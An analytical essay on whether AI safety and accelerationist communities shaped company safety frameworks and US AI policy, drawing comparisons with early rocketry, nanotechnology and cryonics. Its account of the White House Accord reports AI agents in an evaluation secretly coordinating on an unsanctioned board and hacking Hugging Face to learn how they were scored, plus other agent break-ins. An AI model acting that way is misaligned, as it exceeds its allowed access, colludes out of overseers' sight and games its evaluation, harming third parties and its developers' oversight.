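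Molecular nanotechnology has a weaker record than rocketry. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which predicted "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules together. He thought they might end scarcity and disease, or copy themselves out of control. Drexler and others founded the Foresight Institute the same year to prepare for them. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to work in so small a space and would stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler answered that his design did not need such fingers. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well this kind of manufacturing would work.

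Forty years after Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built an assembler of the kind it describes. But in 1981 Drexler had suggested starting by designing new proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for learning to do that. So one part of the vision has come true without the revolution Drexler expected to follow. Governments also spent a great deal of money on "nanotechnology", but most of it went to chemistry, materials and electronics rather than assemblers.

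Supporters of cryonics freeze people who have just died, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, made the case for this in *The Prospect of Immortality*, published commercially in 1964. A cryonics group froze the first person in 1967, and others have since frozen several hundred more. In the 1970s one Californian group ran short of money and let several of its bodies thaw. Nobody has ever revived a frozen person. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys that they had kept at very low temperatures for up to 100 days, and the kidneys worked. But that doesn't show that a frozen brain would keep its memories, and supporters of cryonics can always explain a failure by saying that the necessary technology doesn't exist yet.

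These two movements show that devoted and technically educated people can wait decades for a revolution that doesn't come. They don't show how often this happens, because deliberately choosing disappointing cases is as misleading as choosing only rocketry. A fair comparison would select movements by how they looked before anyone knew the outcome, and count how many were right about their central claim. If two in ten were right, 20% would be a reasonable starting probability for a new movement of the same kind. People would still argue over which movements belonged on the list.

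### Separating the claims

Even in rocketry, the enthusiasts were right about some things and wrong about others. Robert Truax, who had run the US Navy's rocket research, forecast in 1980 that 50,000 people would be living and working in space by 2000. In 2000 there were three, according to an essay in *Natural History*. The essay also cites a 1967 *Wall Street Journal* report that most experts thought people could land on Mars by 1985, and RAND Corporation forecasts that gave a 60% chance of a crewed Moon base by 1986. Spaceflight progressed less than all of these forecasts predicted, though the Moon base miss alone would prove nothing, since an event given a 60% chance should fail to happen two times in five.

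The enthusiasts were wrong about what people would choose to do once space travel was possible. The Saturn V rocket carried people to the Moon, and then the money for it ran out. The United States had paid for the Moon landings to beat the Soviet Union, and in November 1962 President Kennedy told NASA's leaders, "I'm not that interested in space." The sceptics had misjudged what was possible. Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before Sputnik.

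The claims of the AI communities can be divided in the same way.

| Kind of claim | Early rocketry | AI safety | AI acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the technology can do | Rockets can work in a vacuum and reach other worlds: right | Machines can become highly capable and still pursue goals their makers did not intend: supported in experiments | AI can become useful for a very wide range of work: right |
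| What will follow | People will settle space: unfulfilled | Advanced AI may escape control and cause human extinction: untested | Unrestrained AI will bring general abundance: untested |
| What matters | Humanity must survive beyond the Earth | Future people count as much as living ones | Growth is good and should have no limit |

No experiment can settle the claims in the last row, and they aren't true just because the community was right about the technology. Tsiolkovsky's equation doesn't support his eugenics, nor does a useful chatbot support the view that growth should have no limit.

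The believers deserve credit for their early claims about the technology. As Farrell points out, their ideas came long before the AI models. They could not have based their views on studying systems that did not exist, which is a reason to discount their confidence, but they were also making predictions rather than explaining events afterwards. AI has since become far more capable than most researchers expected, and people who predicted that when it was unfashionable have earned some trust on similar questions.

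Truax knew rockets well and still misjudged what people would do with them, so trust in a community's technical judgment should not automatically extend to its predictions about how people will use the technology. His mistake only partly applies to AI, because settling space required a sponsor to pay for decades with little return, whereas AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it. Powerful AI is therefore much less likely than the Moon base to stall because customers and governments lose interest. Whether it leads to extinction also depends on whether developers can fix dangerous faults and whether governments stop them if they can't. Whether it leads to general abundance depends on who owns the systems and how they share the gains. The space enthusiasts were worst at predicting choices like these.

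## How to tell what a belief community has changed in AI

A belief community can change the future even if its predictions are wrong. Many people credit the AI safety community with the tests that companies run on new models, and accelerationists with the American government's resistance to AI regulation since 2025. Each community got at least some of what it wanted, but people with more money and power often wanted the same things, so these outcomes don't prove that either community had influence.

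Political scientists test claims like these with process tracing. A researcher takes a single case, works out what evidence each step in the supposed causal chain should have left, and looks for it.

### Hoop tests and smoking-gun tests

Two of the method's tests are especially useful here. A *hoop test* checks something that must be true if the claim is true. If a man is accused of shooting someone in Pasadena, for example, he must have been in Pasadena that day. Proof that he was in Moscow clears him, but his being in Pasadena does little to show he is guilty, because thousands of other people were there too.

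A *smoking-gun test* is hard to pass, and passing it strongly supports the claim. According to BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, the name comes from finding a murder suspect holding a recently fired gun. Failing to find the gun weakens the case only a little, since the suspect could have thrown it away.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, warns against applying these categories rigidly, and a note added in 2019 recommends Bayes' theorem for treating them as matters of degree. Suppose that a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. With some invented figures, the tests work out like this:

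| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if the evidence turns up | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

A lack of evidence that a belief community influenced AI companies means little, because the companies' internal messages are mostly private. Siddiqi, by contrast, could search Russian archives for signs that Soviet engineers had read Tsiolkovsky's philosophy.

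### Five questions from rocketry

The history of rocketry suggests five questions to ask about any claim that a belief community changed something.

1. **Did the idea reach the people who decided?** This is a hoop test. Tsiolkovsky's mysticism seems to fail it as an explanation of the Soviet space programme, because Siddiqi found no sign that the leading engineers knew of it.
2. **Did the idea come first?** This is also a hoop test. Jack Parsons was firing rockets years before he discovered Thelema, so Thelema can't have started him off.
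3. **Would money or security alone predict the same choice?** If so, the choice says little about belief. The Air Corps wanted heavy aircraft to take off from short runways, which is enough to explain why it paid for JATO.
4. **When belief and interest conflicted, which won?** A costly choice can come close to a smoking gun. Frank Malina left a successful career in rocketry partly because he hated planning for another war.
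5. **Did the same thing happen where the community was absent?** German aircraft factories also used camp prisoners, so the dream of space is not needed to explain slave labour on the V-2. The answer can be unobtainable, as it is for Bainbridge's claim that there would have been no large rocket so soon without the enthusiasts.

Michaud asked similar questions about the American space groups of the 1970s and 1980s. A former congressional staff member and a former NASA official, both close to the decision on whether to cancel a planned Jupiter probe, told him that the groups had not saved it, though some people credited them with doing so. Michaud attributes President Reagan's approval of a space station mainly to NASA, the aerospace industry and Reagan's own convictions, although several of the groups had long wanted one.

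The groups did help defeat the Moon treaty, but Michaud points out that they were opposing a proposal rather than asking taxpayers for a large sum. Blocking a measure is usually easier than creating one, so accelerationists, who mostly want to prevent rules, may win more often than safety advocates without having more influence.

### Companies' safety frameworks

In a safety framework, an AI company says which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. The tests might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or copy itself to another machine. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own.

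By May 2023, the idea of testing AI models for dangerous capabilities had reached OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small nonprofit called ARC Evals test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. Early experiments suggested that it could not. ARC Evals, which later became the evaluator METR, was part of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading writer on the AI Alignment Forum. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and using the results to decide whether to train or release them. Shevlane's co-authors included Christiano and staff from all three companies.

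For Anthropic, the evidence of influence is close to conclusive. In its 2023 policy, the company thanked ARC Evals for leading the development of such policies and said the group's framework had "inspired our approach". Anthropic would be unlikely to write this if it had arrived at the idea alone. But several of its founders already belonged to the safety community, so the idea did not have to spread far to reach the company's leaders.

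The timing also fits, since ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before the White House announced its first voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023. A government fact sheet, copied on Longterm Wiki, lists seven companies in that first round and eight more in September. But some of the ideas were older than the AI safety community. Software companies had long paid people to attack their systems, and Anthropic based its "AI Safety Levels" on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

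Commercial and security concerns could have produced some kind of framework without any fear of superintelligence. A company that helped a terrorist would face lawsuits and angry governments, and security agencies care about biological weapons and hacking whatever they think about the far future. The believers' influence is easier to see in things we would not expect from these concerns alone.

The best candidate for such a change is the focus on loss of control, the danger that people might become unable to correct or stop an AI system. *Whose Safety?* reports that most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, and most set no threshold for discrimination. In 2023 hardly any customers were asking for protection against a model that escaped its makers' control, but banks and employers already had legal reasons to worry about biased software. Companies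 guided by ordinary commercial caution would have put discrimination ahead of loss of control.

Two companies wrote frameworks closer to that prediction. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee. Cohere, which sells AI mainly to businesses, includes discriminatory results among the harms that can arise in ordinary use. The contrast suggests that the safety community influenced what the leading companies chose to worry about. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because a chip-maker and a supplier of business software face different risks from a company building the most powerful models.

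When safety and commercial interest conflicted, the results were mixed. In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The safeguards cost money and could annoy legitimate users. A month earlier, OpenAI had revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The company argued that stopping would not help if its competitors carried on.

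In September 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The framework did not prevent this. But ignored warnings that end in disaster get more publicity than warnings that prevent one, so a few well-known failures can't show how often the frameworks work.

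Companies without close ties to the safety community have published frameworks too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish them, and since January 2026 California law has required the largest developers to do so. But the companies without close ties were copying an existing model under pressure from governments, some of which had taken advice from the safety community. They are no more independent of the first frameworks than the Soviet rocket societies were of Goddard and Oberth. A company not covered by these promises and laws would be a better comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published no such framework when it released its R1 model in January 2025, but one company is too few to support a conclusion.

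The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that the safety community designed much of these frameworks and supplied many of the early tests, but only weakly supports the larger claim that the frameworks have made companies act more safely. To judge how much governments contributed to the design, historians would need the drafts of the 2023 policies, the minutes of the boards that approved them and the companies' correspondence with officials. They would also need the companies' records of release decisions, including any launches that a test result delayed or cancelled, to judge the frameworks' effect.

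### The American push to limit AI regulation

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). That summer, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the measure 99 to 1. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes an executive order Trump then issued in December 2025, which set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and tied that process to federal grants. In January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge such laws.

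Accelerationists had access to the people making these decisions. Marc Andreessen, who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and Ben Horowitz, the co-founder of his investment firm, endorsed Trump in July 2024. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, became a White House adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, its former managing partner, is now a vice-chair of the government's AI task force.

They also had money. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Safety advocates have wealthy backers too. In February 2026 Anthropic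 gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards on AI. This spending shows what the donors wanted, but not whether it changed any official's decision.

The claim that effective accelerationism gave Trump the idea of light AI regulation fails a hoop test, because the policy came before the movement. In 2020, during Trump's first term, his budget office told federal agencies to avoid needlessly holding back AI with regulation. The first effective accelerationist accounts appeared two years later, and Andreessen published his manifesto in 2023. The movement could still have strengthened the policy or helped to defeat particular rules.

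We would expect most of the policy from commercial interest and rivalry with China alone. Companies save money if they don't have to follow fifty sets of state rules, and investors gain when those companies grow. Officials who expect AI to decide which country is strongest have a reason to resist anything that might slow American developers. Trump's order of January 2025 made it government policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Effective accelerationism's 2022 principles, by contrast, were about the growth of intelligence throughout the universe, which gives little reason to care whether America or China comes first. The order contains no idea as distinctive of the accelerationists as concern about loss of control is of the safety community.

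O'Neill and colleagues state that accelerationist ideology is influencing AI development. They describe the ideology but do not trace it to any decision.

#### The order Trump cancelled in May 2026

The best evidence for accelerationist influence comes from a few days in May 2026, when Trump was due to sign an order creating some oversight of the most powerful new models, but no licensing system. He called off the signing hours before the ceremony, when the White House had already sent invitations and some executives were travelling to Washington. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that he disliked the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

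People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had talked the White House out of an order that was ready to sign. They succeeded because they could appeal to "the accelerationist crowd", which included officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice-president's office. If this account is right, people inside the government who wanted faster AI development helped to stop the order.

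That is not yet evidence of effective accelerationism's influence. Semafor could have used "accelerationist" for anyone who wanted AI to develop quickly, and the argument it attributes to accelerationists is that regulation would hamper the United States in its race with China. The word "Cosmism" made some Russian thinkers look more connected than they were, and "accelerationist" may do the same here. A historian would want to know whether these officials had read the manifestos, followed the movement's accounts or used its arguments in their own memos.

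The callers' beliefs do not explain the episode well either. Musk has often warned that AI could destroy humanity, and in March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But by 2026 he owned a company that the order would have affected, and his business interest, or his distrust of the government, seems to have outweighed his fear. Zuckerberg had an AI business to protect too. OpenAI supported the order, however, so we can't assume that every AI company opposed oversight for commercial reasons.

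The victory lasted less than two weeks before Trump signed a similar order (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, Associated Press). According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides had persuaded him that he could not put off the subject indefinitely. The new version gave the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before their release, down from 90 in the earlier draft. Aides changed little else of substance. If the accelerationists deserve all the credit, they delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the review period by 60 days.

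Different factions in the White House seem to have taken turns winning during the two weeks. The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, attributes the confusion in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) to the administration's contradictory impulses on regulation and its openness to outside interests. That explanation is more convincing than the idea that the government had adopted a single philosophy.

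#### Accelerationists' defeats and other governments

Accelerationists' beliefs and financial interests nearly always favor the same policies, so it is hard to test which matters more. Immigration at least shows a limit to their influence, because nationalist politics prevailed over both. Many technology investors want American companies to hire engineers from abroad, and some of Trump's supporters attacked Krishnan in December 2024 for taking that view. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled workers.

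The same coalition disagrees about regulation. According to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, much of Trump's MAGA movement favours regulating AI. The Senate's 99–1 vote also shows that being a Republican was not enough to make a senator support a ban on state laws. So party ideology alone can't explain the White House's policy, and the lobbying by investors and companies probably mattered.

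Other governments have loosened AI rules without a strong accelerationist movement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the main requirements of the European Union's AI Act, after European companies complained that the rules would leave them behind. The American government had also been pressing for changes, so this isn't a fully independent case. California, by contrast, is home to many of the movement's leading figures but still passed a safety law for the largest AI developers in September 2025.

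Investors with accelerationist views had access to the White House and probably helped to weaken particular measures, above all in May 2026. There is not enough evidence to show that their philosophy caused the policy, which was older than the movement and suited many people who had never heard of accelerationism. The documents most likely to change this judgement are notes of the May telephone calls, drafts of the order, and messages between the callers and the officials they appealed to. The public can't request Trump's presidential records until five years after he leaves office, which would be January 2034 if he serves his full term.

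### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It mentions possible future laws but has no penalties, and at first it had no deadlines.

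Zuckerberg wrote the Accord four months after helping to stop an order on AI oversight. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had the week before, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg was sitting next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support. People familiar with the meeting told Politico that administration officials had also helped to shape the text.

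There are at least four possible explanations: the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, public pressure, the companies' own interests, and years of advocacy by people worried about AI. Collier (2019) stresses that rival explanations do not have to exclude one another, and each of these may explain a different part of what happened.

#### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI scored the evaluation rather than the answers. OpenAI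 called the attack a "warning shot".

The Accord's wording matches this incident closely enough to be good evidence that such incidents influenced the text. The companies promised to work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is more specific than one would expect from a general safety statement. The July attack may not have been the only incident the drafters had in mind, since The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had also disclosed agents breaking into other companies' systems.

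They don't fully explain why there was an accord at all. The government was already moving towards oversight before July. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May to let a federal centre test early versions of their models. Trump signed his order in June. Companies had also made similar voluntary promises in 2023, three years before the break-in, though the attack probably made a new pact more urgent.

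#### Public pressure and company interest

The public was worried too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and communities across the country were fighting plans for new data centres. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears. This would explain why Trump wanted a public event before November, but not why he settled for voluntary promises, since voters who wanted AI to slow down might have preferred a law.

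The companies' interests explain that part better. An industry that wanted to calm the public and avoid stricter rules would be expected to produce a short text without penalties, drafted by the head of one of the companies it covers. Zuckerberg's opposition to the May order makes this explanation more likely. Trump praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing". But by the same reasoning Microsoft and Amazon should also have signed, and they did not, although their leaders, Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch. Perhaps they thought they would gain nothing from it, or objected to a rival's draft. Their reasons could help explain how the others weighed the drawbacks of signing.

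#### Advocacy and people outside both camps

Safety advocates had been asking for outside checks on AI companies for years, and the Accord contains some. But outside auditing is much older than AI safety. Companies already hire auditors to check their accounts, and AI ethics researchers had called for audits of algorithms long before the Accord. In a December statement, the White House also referred to monitoring "the alignment of models", a phrase the safety community did much to popularise. This shows that the community's vocabulary had reached the government, but not that its arguments had persuaded anyone there.

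Advocates also failed to get some of what they asked for that summer. The June order relied on a framework for reviewing advanced models, and Forlini reported in August that the government was keeping it secret (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Accord, signed three weeks later, was a set of company promises and did not open the government's own process to the public. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development of the most advanced models, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated the problem as largely solved, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

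Some people belong to neither the safety community nor the accelerationist one, so supporting or doubting audits isn't enough to place someone in either. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a position outside both in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think how soon its effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

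The essay mainly recommends reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which it calls the most neglected defence against AI's risks. An official with these views could favour outside auditors without fearing extinction, or oppose a particular rule without believing that progress must never slow. The essay appeared after the Accord and so cannot have influenced it, but it shows why agreement with a community's policy is weak evidence of that community's influence. Similarly, a politician's vote against a regulation is weak evidence that accelerationists influenced it.

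Their position also suggests a better way to measure the Accord. If organisations determine what AI does to society, its promises matter only when they change what staff do, who can stop a release, and how quickly a company repairs a fault.

#### The December deadlines

At a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to their first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the Accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls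 are meant to stop models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", which again recalls the July break-in.

A deadline makes the promises easier to check than they were in September, but they are still not binding, and the auditors have no set date to finish their work. Hiring an auditor also does not show that the Accord changed anything, because some of these companies already used outside evaluators. OpenAI, for example, let ARC Evals test GPT-4 in 2023. Better evidence would be companies that had no outside evaluator before September and have one in January.

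For now, the Accord's form looks mostly like the companies' work, and its timing and promises about hacking look like a response to the incidents and to public alarm. Safety advocates probably helped make outside evaluation a familiar idea, but nobody has shown that they caused this agreement. Zuckerberg's first draft would help show how much each party contributed, especially if read alongside the White House's changes and any messages about why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out. The auditors' contracts would show whether auditors may examine unreleased models, and whether they may publish their findings without the company's permission.

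Some of the documents may come out in court. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, November 2026). If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages about the evaluation and any warnings that came before it. Those messages could show whether OpenAI's staff applied its safety framework when doing so would have slowed the company down.
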